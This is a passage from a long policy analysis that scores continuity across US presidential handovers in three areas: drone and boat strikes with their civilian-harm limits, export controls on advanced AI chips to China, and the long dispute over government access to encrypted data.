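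Trump calls the strikes a necessary escalation against drugs that kill Americans. Critics answer that the fentanyl behind many overdoses usually comes overland from Mexico, as the Associated Press reported in *Death toll 211* (Hays Post, 2026). In June 2026 senators demanded unedited video of the strikes.

The campaign against al-Qaeda gave rise to the idea that the United States can be in an armed conflict with a scattered group in countries it is not at war with. Trump applied that idea to smugglers without asking Congress for a new law.

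### The Pentagon's civilian-harm program

In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul hit a man the military had mistaken for a terrorist planning to attack the airport. *Reason* noted that officials admitted the mistake only after journalists investigated. A year later Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin adopted a plan to reduce, investigate and respond to civilian harm across the armed forces, and in December 2022 Congress wrote the plan's research center into law.

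Hegseth has moved the department the other way. In February 2025 he fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". Human Rights Watch (March 2026) accused his department of deliberately weakening the posts and mechanisms meant to keep the military within the laws of war. A secretary can't repeal the law on the research center, but can leave the center short of staff and influence.

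Outside groups and the Pentagon still report some civilian deaths. In March 2025 Trump began a publicly acknowledged air war against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Costs of War project at Brown University had counted 208 civilian deaths in Yemen in Trump's second term and that the Pentagon had acknowledged 153. The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 civilian deaths from 339 strikes in 53 days, compared with 21 in the year-long campaign under Biden. Most of these strikes were not covert attacks on individual suspects, so the table of presidencies leaves them out, but they show how much force the president could use outside the counterterrorism rules.

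### Did the limits save civilians?

Skeptics argue that the rules mainly made the strikes look better. Biden's memorandum exempted strikes to protect partner forces under attack, and New America's *The United States Should Provide a Detailed Accounting of its Operations* (2023) found that the military had classified almost all its operations in Somalia under Biden as defense of partner forces. In Yemen, *Trump Continues Yemen Drone War With Virtually No Media Attention* (2026) reports eight US drone strikes in Biden's last year, although the military had claimed none against al-Qaeda there since 2020. Obama's administration did not individually acknowledge the hundreds of civilian deaths that local sources reported in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan.

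Some evidence points against continuity. Airwars credits the 2013 standard with a marked fall in reported civilian deaths. The Bureau recorded no civilian deaths from the 38 strikes in Yemen in 2016, but Airwars found dozens after the change in 2017. Strikes and civilian deaths fell sharply again in Biden's first year. According to The Week, strikes in Somalia fell from roughly 75 in 2020 to fewer than 10 in 2021.

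Strikes and civilian deaths only partly followed changes in the rules. In the Bureau's data, civilian deaths per strike were already falling during Obama's first term, before the 2013 guidance, so the guidance may partly have written down what drone crews were already doing. In Pakistan, the number of US strikes fell from 128 in 2010 to three in 2016, possibly because the United States had run out of targets. Strikes in Yemen also fell from their 2017 peak to 21 declared or likely actions in 2019, while Trump's loose rules were still in force. In Yemen under Trump, ground raids made up at most 3% of US actions but caused at least 40% of the minimum estimate of civilian deaths. One raid in January 2017, months before the new rules, killed at least twenty civilians.

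The rules seem to have affected the number of strikes more than the danger each one posed to civilians. New America attributes 6 to 31 civilian deaths to the 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, at most about one for every seven strikes. The official figures for Obama's years imply a rate at least that high. Airwars counts more civilian deaths in Somalia, which makes this comparison shaky. If it is roughly right, the looser rules raised the toll mostly by allowing more strikes, and the number of strikes is the better measure of whether a limit had any effect.

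### Scoring the case

| Handover | Agency preference | Power | Limits | Log of later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Bush to Obama | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2013: near-certainty rule; 2016: yearly public counts |
| 2017, Obama to Trump | Kept | Kept | Changed in detail | 2019: Trump ends the yearly counts |
| 2021, Trump to Biden | Kept, on thin evidence | Kept | Changed in detail | 2022: new memorandum and civilian-harm plan |
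| 2025, Biden to Trump | Kept, on thin evidence | Changed in detail | Changed in detail | By November 2026: 73 boat strikes |

No change of administration ended the power to carry out these strikes, but the 2025 handover does not count as "kept" because the boat strikes, which began less than eight months after the inauguration, extended the power to a new kind of target on a new legal theory. Obama also widened the campaign in his first year, with a December 2009 strike in Yemen that killed dozens of civilians. The 2009 handover still counts as "kept" because the target was al-Qaeda and the legal claim was the same one Bush had used.

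The limits on strikes changed within a year of three of the four handovers. The "changed in detail" marks for 2017 and 2025 are close calls, because both times the White House gave up most of its control over individual strikes. The 2017 rules kept the standard for protecting civilians, but nobody outside government knows whether the 2025 directive did. If it did not, the 2025 mark should be "reversed".

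The evidence of what the agencies wanted is strongest for 2009. According to the Cato Institute's review of Glennon's book, Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, and other senior officials set out to scare the incoming Obama team into leaving counterterrorism policy alone. The top lawyers at the State Department and the Pentagon both compared the military's pressure for more targeted killing to a runaway train. Luke Hartig, a former National Security Council official, told Airwars that in 2017 there was a strong desire to "take the handcuffs off", followed by something of a backlash after American deaths. The evidence for 2025 comes mostly from unnamed officials and from Hegseth, who is a political appointee.

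Even the 2009 pressure may not explain why Obama kept the program. As a candidate in 2007, he said he would strike al-Qaeda leaders in Pakistan if its government would not act, so he broke no promise by continuing. None of the four incoming presidents had campaigned on ending drone strikes, so this power's survival is a weaker test of continuity than Trump's reversal on Section 702.

A forecaster would have predicted the limits on these strikes better by knowing who won each election than by assuming no change. The rules loosened both times Trump took office and tightened when Biden did. Trump was the only Republican to take office in that period, so it is unclear whether another Republican president would have loosened them too.

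## Export controls on chips

Controls on selling advanced computer chips to China mostly grew from 2015 to January 2025, under presidents of both parties, while the rules on drone strikes moved back and forth as the presidency changed hands. The chip controls then changed direction several times within Trump's second term. The disputed chips are now mainly those that train and run AI models. The California company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them.

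### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It descends from Cold War rules that once covered encryption software too. An exporter has to check the product, the destination and the buyer:

1. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive product a code. Most advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 or 4A090, according to the Compute Law Blog.
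2. The code determines which destinations require a license. For AI chips these include China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.
3. The Entity List names companies and institutions that BIS considers a security risk. Selling to them can require a license even for ordinary goods.
4. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments review license applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all of them. Under "case-by-case review" they may approve a sale that meets set conditions.

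BIS rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, so a company can't get around the rules by selling several small, efficient chips instead of a large one.

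Since Taiwan makes most of these chips, a rule covering only shipments from the United States would achieve little. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC needs a US license to sell certain chips to Chinese customers, even if the chips never pass through the United States. If a foreign company violates the rule, BIS can impose civil penalties of up to $374,474 per violation and cut off the company's supply of American technology.

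### Tightening under three presidents, 2015 to January 2025

In 2015 the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. It put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List because it believed their machines supported work on nuclear explosives. In June 2016 China unveiled an even faster supercomputer that ran on Chinese-designed processors. Critics of the controls cite this machine as evidence that refusing to sell pushes China to build substitutes.

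The first big test of export controls in Trump's first term involved the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which had admitted shipping American goods to Iran. In April 2018, BIS found that ZTE had also lied about punishing the staff responsible and barred it from buying American parts for seven years. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. Trump then complained on Twitter that too many jobs in China had been lost and told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. The department settled for a $1 billion fine and lifted the ban in July. The Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defense bill that would have restored the ban, but negotiators removed that provision from the final version.

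Trump's first administration was more consistent about Huawei, a larger Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei still got chips from TSMC, so in 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to stop those sales. The administration also pressed the Netherlands to block sales to China of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Since 2019 the Dutch government has not let ASML ship one to China, and Chinese factories have struggled to make the most advanced chips without them.

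Biden kept these measures and added seven more Chinese supercomputing organizations to the Entity List in April 2021. On October 7, 2022, BIS went much further and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and a chip-to-chip data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links.

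In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. BIS also began to require licenses for buyers anywhere in the world that were headquartered in a restricted country, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP was only about 2,400, but it had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running trained AI models. In December 2024 BIS restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips use and again extended its rules on foreign-made products.

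BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before Biden left office, extended the license requirement to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could still buy freely. Most other countries got an allocation of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A company that passed BIS's security checks could get its own allocation, which did not count against the country's. The rule also covered, for the first time, the weights (the numbers learned in training) of the most powerful closed AI models.

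### Changes of direction in Trump's second term

The Trump administration never enforced that worldwide system, but in April 2025 it tightened the controls on China by notifying Nvidia in a letter that the H20, which was below the published thresholds, now needed a license. Nvidia warned investors that it would take a charge of up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments.

In July, days after Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. On August 11 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. He said he had first asked for 20%.

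This arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law forbids charging a fee for a license application. The arrangement also produced little revenue, because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and Nvidia sold very few.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and that the government would take 25%. The form of the payment also changed. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that chips bound for China would presumably first enter the United States for laboratory testing and incur a 25% import tariff. An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

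The new licensing rule took effect on January 15, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that sales will not divert factory capacity from American orders, and buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use.

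| Date | Test for sales to China | Effect on Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second | A100 and H100 barred; A800 and H800 allowed |
| October 2023 | TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with high performance density | A800 and H800 barred; H20 allowed |
| April 2025 | Memory or link speed equal to the H20's | H20 barred |
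| July 2025 | Same test, but licenses promised | H20 allowed |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review if TPP is under 21,000 and memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second | H200 allowed under conditions; newer Blackwell chips still barred |

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

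The administration acted in November, during a scandal at Nvidia. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Huang had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy and that Nvidia had reinstated him 11 days later. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the new rule the first policy response to the scandal.

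Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since November 19. Exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, about 760 H200-class chips, at one data center or across several linked ones. The rule applies even if the owner starts serving Chinese customers only after buying the chips. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

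BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on, but it exempted qualifying American-owned customers. The same document formally repealed most of Biden's worldwide rule. The public can comment on the new controls until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still revise them.

The announcement suggests a dispute inside the government. BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to disclaim authorship of its own regulation, and the wording implies that the tougher line did not come from Commerce, which had defended the H200 sales in January.

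### The chip measures in the defense bill

Members of Congress who wanted tighter controls twice tried to attach them to the annual defense authorization bill. The 2025 attempt was the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority for chips over buyers in China. The Senate included it in its version of the bill, but negotiators dropped it in December after the White House resisted (The Hill, 2025). Trump announced the H200 sales within days.

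In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures to the next bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking on some chips, and the MATCH Act would further restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften them, according to Mills (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

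The Nvidia scandal gave the supporters new momentum. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, approved attaching all three bills on December 3. House Republicans published the text of the defense bill on December 8. According to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), from Russia's state news agency RIA Novosti, the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse every license to sell the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern". It would also cap total shipments of covered chips to China and Macau at 50% of shipments to US users, the same ratio as in Trump's January rule. The RIA Novosti report mentions neither the tracking measure nor the equipment measure.

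If Congress passes the bill in that form, the H200 decision will probably stand, but the law would put a legal limit on it and the president could no longer allow sales of Blackwell chips. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because it also contains the military spending he wants.

### The dispute over selling

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the security case in a September 2022 speech. He argued that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, as it had been for years, and that it needed as large a lead as possible in a few fields, including advanced chips. AI can help design weapons, break codes and analyze intelligence, so on this view a chip sold to a Chinese internet company may also strengthen the Chinese military.

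Some conservatives hold a version of this position today. Scissors and Wong write in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that Washington can't credibly claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

Huang made the commercial case against the controls in May 2025, calling them a failure and saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years while Chinese competitors grew. That July, Lutnick added a strategic argument for selling China enough chips, though not the best ones, to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. When the H200 rule came out, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026)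 opposed putting chip controls in the defense bill, arguing that they would harm the American AI chip industry.

Nvidia would profit from the sales it recommends, but that doesn't make Huang's argument wrong. Both sides want American companies to stay ahead, but disagree about whether chip sales do more to hold back China's chipmakers or to speed up its AI companies. The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the model behind its early 2025 breakthrough on about 2,000 H800s, the chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 threshold, which shows that the controls let through capable chips. But its founder had said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the bans on advanced chips, not a lack of money, so the controls also had some effect.

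Lutnick's theory did badly in its first test. It works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent on American chips, and in 2025 Beijing told them not to buy the H20. Chinese officials were already committed to self-sufficiency, which weakens both the claim that American sales would have persuaded them to give it up and the claim that the controls caused China's drive for its own chips. The controls probably made that drive more urgent, though.

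### Scoring the case

The controls restrict companies, so they count as government power in the scoring. Rules that bind officials, such as the ban on charging for license applications, count as limits. The 2009 handover has no score because chip sales to China were not yet a major dispute.

| Handover | Agency preference | Power | Limits | Log of later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Obama to Trump | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2018: ZTE barred, then reprieved; new export law. 2019–20: Huawei rules |
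| 2021, Trump to Biden | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2022–24: three rounds of chip rules |
| 2025, Biden to Trump | Kept, on divided evidence | Changed in detail | Changed in detail | November 2026: remote-access rule |

Two of the 2025 marks are close calls. The scoring rule goes by practice, and companies never had to comply with most of Biden's worldwide system, so the power is not marked "reversed" even though Trump abandoned that system. A count of rules on paper would mark it "reversed". The H200 rule fell within the one-year window by only five days. On limits, the ban on fees is still law, but the administration found a way to collect money on licensed sales.

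The evidence on what the agencies wanted in 2025 is mixed. Commerce's leaders publicly defended the president's decisions, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reportedly talked Trump out of offering Blackwell chips to China before he met Xi Jinping in October 2025. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, federal prosecutors in Texas publicized a case against smugglers of H100s and H200s, and the US attorney described such chips as integral to modern military applications.

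The table compares two dates a year apart, so it misses most of what happened between them. The government barred the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, but the table shows only that the chip went from needing no license to needing one. A forecast of "no change" in which Nvidia chips China could buy would have been wrong three times in nine months, in April, July and December. None of these shifts coincided with a change of administration. Two of them loosened the controls, and the president made both of those decisions himself.

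Trump's reprieve for ZTE in 2018 fits the same pattern. Each time, he treated a security restriction as something to trade, and members of both parties objected. After the H20 decision, twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, also opposed the sales. When Trump and Xi met again in September 2026, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi.

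Continuity looks stronger over a longer period. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, who advise companies on these rules, see steady expansion since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The basic restrictions on China survived the change of party in 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licenses under the 2023 rule. A forecast of "no change" would therefore have been right that the controls would remain, but a poor guide to which chips they would stop.

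The defense bill could make the second kind of forecast easier, because a president can't lift a statutory ban alone.

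## Encryption and government access

The export rules that now cover AI chips once covered encryption software, which the government classed as a munition. It lifted most of those restrictions by 2000. For more than thirty years, under presidents of both parties, the FBI has asked for a way to read encrypted messages and phone data when it has a court order. Congress has never required phone makers or messaging services to provide that access.

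### Who holds the key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. If a company holds the key, as most email providers do, it can unscramble a message when a court orders it to. End-to-end encryption leaves the keys only on the devices of the people communicating. On an app such as Signal it works roughly like this:

1. Each phone generates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which the app's server gives to anyone who wants to write to the owner.
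2. The sender's phone combines its own private key with the recipient's public key to compute a shared secret. The recipient's phone does the reverse and arrives at the same secret, which never crosses the network.
3. Both phones use that secret to derive a new key for each message, and they delete each key after use.
4. The server passes on the scrambled text but can't read it.

An iPhone encrypts its stored data with a key that depends on the owner's passcode and a secret number built into the hardware, so Apple can't simply unlock the phone for the police. The Intercept's *How to Protect Yourself From the Salt Typhoon Hack* (2024) points out that end-to-end encryption doesn't help once someone has broken into a phone at either end, and that the FBI can still search phones case by case.

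Exceptional access would give the government a built-in way to read encrypted data when it has legal authority. A company or an agency could keep a spare key. An app could also secretly add an investigator to a chat, as two officials at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, proposed in 2018. The FBI prefers the phrase "responsibly managed encryption", meaning encryption that lets companies hand over readable messages under a court order.

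Many cryptographers say that giving governments access to encrypted data weakens security for everyone. Fifteen of them made the case in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Access requires keeping spare keys for as long as the police might want them, whereas good systems delete keys within moments. It also adds code that can contain mistakes, and foreign spies would work hard to reach any store of spare keys. A company that builds access for the US government would also find it difficult to refuse the Chinese government.

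Intruders have already exploited wiretap systems built for police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown hackers used the one in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

Supporters of access compare it to an ordinary search warrant. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reported a British government spokesperson's argument that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. Cryptographers answer that a warrant for one house doesn't require a weaker lock on every house. Supporters also point out that Apple and Google already guard the keys that approve software updates, which a thief could use to take over millions of phones. But a few employees use those keys, on a company's own schedule, whereas an access system would have to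 answer thousands of police requests. The experts agree that access adds risk but disagree about how much risk the evidence it yields would justify.

### The Clipper chip

The NSA had largely designed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls, before Bill Clinton took office. He announced it in April 1993, in his third month. Each chip had its own key, which the government split in two and stored at separate agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a wiretap order could collect both halves of the chip's key, rebuild it and decrypt the call.

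Using the Clipper chip was voluntary. The administration hoped that government purchases would make Clipper phones the standard, but American companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a phone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, which made the first Clipper phones, found a way around the spare keys. The chip accepted any block of data that passed a check with only 65,536 possible values. By trying random blocks for about 40 minutes, a user could find a fake one that passed and then use the government's cipher without giving the police a working key. That was too slow for an ordinary call, but it badly damaged the scheme's credibility. Few private customers bought the phones, and by 1996 the government had abandoned the scheme.

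In October 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to build their networks so that the FBI and other police agencies can carry out wiretaps. The law doesn't require a phone company to decrypt a customer's messages unless the company supplied the encryption and has the key. It also left out online services, which few people then used for conversation.

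### Export rules, 1996 to 2000

Until 1996, software companies could easily export only weak encryption, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found a key in eight days by trying possible values on his institute's computers. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. Because few companies wanted to write two versions of a product, the export limit also weakened the encryption in products Americans bought.

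In November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for spare keys. FBI director Louis Freeh wanted more, and in 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill requiring government access in encryption products sold inside the United States, which is the closest the FBI has come to a general mandate. Other committees approved versions without that requirement, and the bill never reached a vote of the full House.

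The key recovery condition didn't last either. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine. By 1999 a majority of House members had signed on to a bill that would have freed most encryption exports. The administration gave way before Congress could force it to, and from January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time government review. The administration also asked Congress for $80 million for an FBI center to help agents deal with encryption, a sign that it now expected them to work around it.

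Encryption policy moved from strict control to near freedom during Clinton's presidency, so comparing him with his predecessor or successor would not show how the change happened. The September 11 attacks did not bring the old policy back. Within days, Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, called for mandatory spare keys, but he dropped the idea a month later, and the Patriot Act did not restrict encryption.

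### "Going dark" under Obama

As conversation moved online, the FBI began to warn that it was "going dark", meaning that it couldn't get messages it had court orders to collect. From 2010, Obama administration officials worked on a bill that would have extended wiretap duties to internet services. In September 2014 Apple released an iPhone operating system that left the company unable to unlock phones for the police, and a month later James Comey, the FBI director, gave a speech asking Congress to act.

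Other parts of the government were less keen. In September 2015 *The Washington Post* published a White House staff paper with three options, none of which involved asking Congress for a law. In October Comey told senators that the administration would not seek one for now. Susan Landau, a computer scientist who has studied wiretapping for decades, noted in The Intercept's report that even Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, endorsed end-to-end encryption. The NSA has reason to take that side, because its job includes protecting American communications as well as intercepting foreign ones.

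### The San Bernardino iPhone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but did not have its passcode. The phone imposed increasingly long waits between wrong guesses and could erase its data after ten.

On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software for that phone to disable the automatic erasure, remove the added delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. The FBI would then have guessed the passcode itself. If the passcode had four digits, a computer could have tried all 10,000 combinations in under 15 minutes.

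The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. The Justice Department argued that the request concerned one phone and that its owner, the county government, had agreed to the search. Apple replied that the same software could open other phones, that the department was seeking similar help in about a dozen other cases, and that Congress had chosen in CALEA not to impose such duties. On February 29, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn accepted much of the argument about Congress and refused to issue a similar order in a drug case.

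No higher court settled the matter. On March 21, the day before the hearing in California, the government asked for a delay because an outside company had offered a way into the phone. A week later the government reported that it had the data and withdrew its request, which left the FBI without the legal precedent it had also wanted. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that officials had gone to court before asking all of the FBI's own technical units, one of which knew of a contractor close to a solution.

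Donald Trump, then running for the Republican nomination, had urged Americans to boycott Apple until it cooperated. In April 2016 Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft bill that would have required companies to decrypt data under court order. The Obama White House declined to support it, and the senators never introduced it.

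### Barr's campaign and the stalled bills

The FBI's complaints continued under Trump. Its director, Christopher Wray, said repeatedly that the bureau had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in a single year. In May 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overstated the number and promised to correct it. Techdirt, a technology blog harshly critical of the FBI, was still waiting for the correction more than six years later. The correct figure matters because the size of the problem is the main evidence for the FBI's case.

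William Barr, who became Attorney General in 2019, made encryption a priority. In October of that year, he and his British and Australian counterparts asked Facebook not to extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging services without giving police a way to access messages. In January 2020, he publicly pressed Apple to unlock two iPhones belonging to a Saudi officer who killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. In May, the FBI announced that it had unlocked them without Apple's help. As in San Bernardino, this weakened the argument that the FBI needed a law requiring companies to provide access.

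Senators introduced two bills that year:

- The EARN IT Act would have exposed online services to more lawsuits over child sexual abuse material. Opponents feared that courts would treat encryption as negligence. The Judiciary Committee approved it in July 2020, after adding protection for encryption, but the full Senate never voted.
- The Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act would have directly required companies to be able to decrypt data under a warrant. It never got a committee vote.

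Under Biden, who kept Christopher Wray as director, the FBI continued to object to encryption that blocked its agents. In July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally, an FBI official told senators that encryption was keeping agents from reading some of the gunman's messages.

Some in Congress are still pursuing the lawsuit approach. In July 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced that he had added the STOP CSAM Act, which would also expose online services to lawsuits over abuse material, to the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, warned on December 4 that the final text could include it. Mullin writes for the EFF, which campaigns against the bill. Liability for damages is not a duty to decrypt, but it could push companies toward encryption that lets them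 read users' messages.

### After Salt Typhoon

In the fall of 2024, officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least eight telecommunications companies. According to The Intercept, they took records of calls and texts around Washington and the content of communications from about 150 people, including Trump and JD Vance. The hackers got in through the interface police use to request wiretaps under CALEA, among other routes, and the FBI disputed that this interface was the only way in. They failed to intercept anything encrypted, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Gizmodo.

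Federal advice then moved toward the cryptographers' position. In early December 2024, the FBI and other agencies issued guidance telling network engineers to encrypt traffic end to end as far as possible, though this concerned the companies' networks more than personal messages. On December 18, as the law firm Cooley (2025) notes, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, went further. CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) told senior officials and politicians to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications" and suggested Signal or similar apps. CISA said the advice was applicable to everyone and issued an updated version in November 2025, under Trump.

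The FBI changed its position only partly. On the press call at which a CISA official said "Encryption is your friend", an FBI official recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, a standard that Signal and iMessage don't meet. The breach is strong evidence that wiretap systems attract spies, but weaker evidence about the risks of a modern access system for encrypted phones, since phone networks are old and poorly secured in many other ways.

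In May 2025 Trump's FBI director described the breach to a Senate committee without asking for access to encrypted data (Patel 2025, *Statement of Kash Patel*). One short budget statement isn't enough to show that the bureau has changed its position.

### Britain's demand on Apple

Britain went further with Apple than the FBI had, because Parliament had given the government the power to do so. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a "technical capability notice", a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. In early 2025 the press reported that Apple had received one. The order targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user's own devices can decrypt most iCloud data. A court filing later indicated that the order covered iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses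 Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing the setting from new British users. MacAnorak's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026) describes how people who had already turned it on still have it, while others with identical iPhones can't get it. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline by mid-November 2026. Apple holds the keys for users who can't get the setting and can hand over their data, so Britain got part of what it wanted without Apple building anything new.

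The Trump administration objected loudly to Britain's demand. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". On August 19, 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop it.

In September 2025 Britain issued a new order, which *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes as limited to users in the UK. American pressure then seems to have faded. A judgment from the British tribunal that hears surveillance complaints (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report in which two senior British figures said the United States was no longer pressing Britain to rescind the order.

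Apple brought a new legal challenge in July 2026. A letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026) in September complained that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General and the Vice President about the case but not Congress. On November 19 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's argument that confirming this would harm national security. The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027.

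The administration's opposition to the British order is compatible with wanting US government access to Americans' phones. Gabbard's stated objection was that a foreign government would read Americans' data, and US pressure reportedly eased once the order covered only British users. The position is therefore not necessarily a reversal for Trump, who had called for a boycott of Apple in 2016.

### Who blocked the FBI, and where

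| Attempt | What officials wanted | Where it stopped | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
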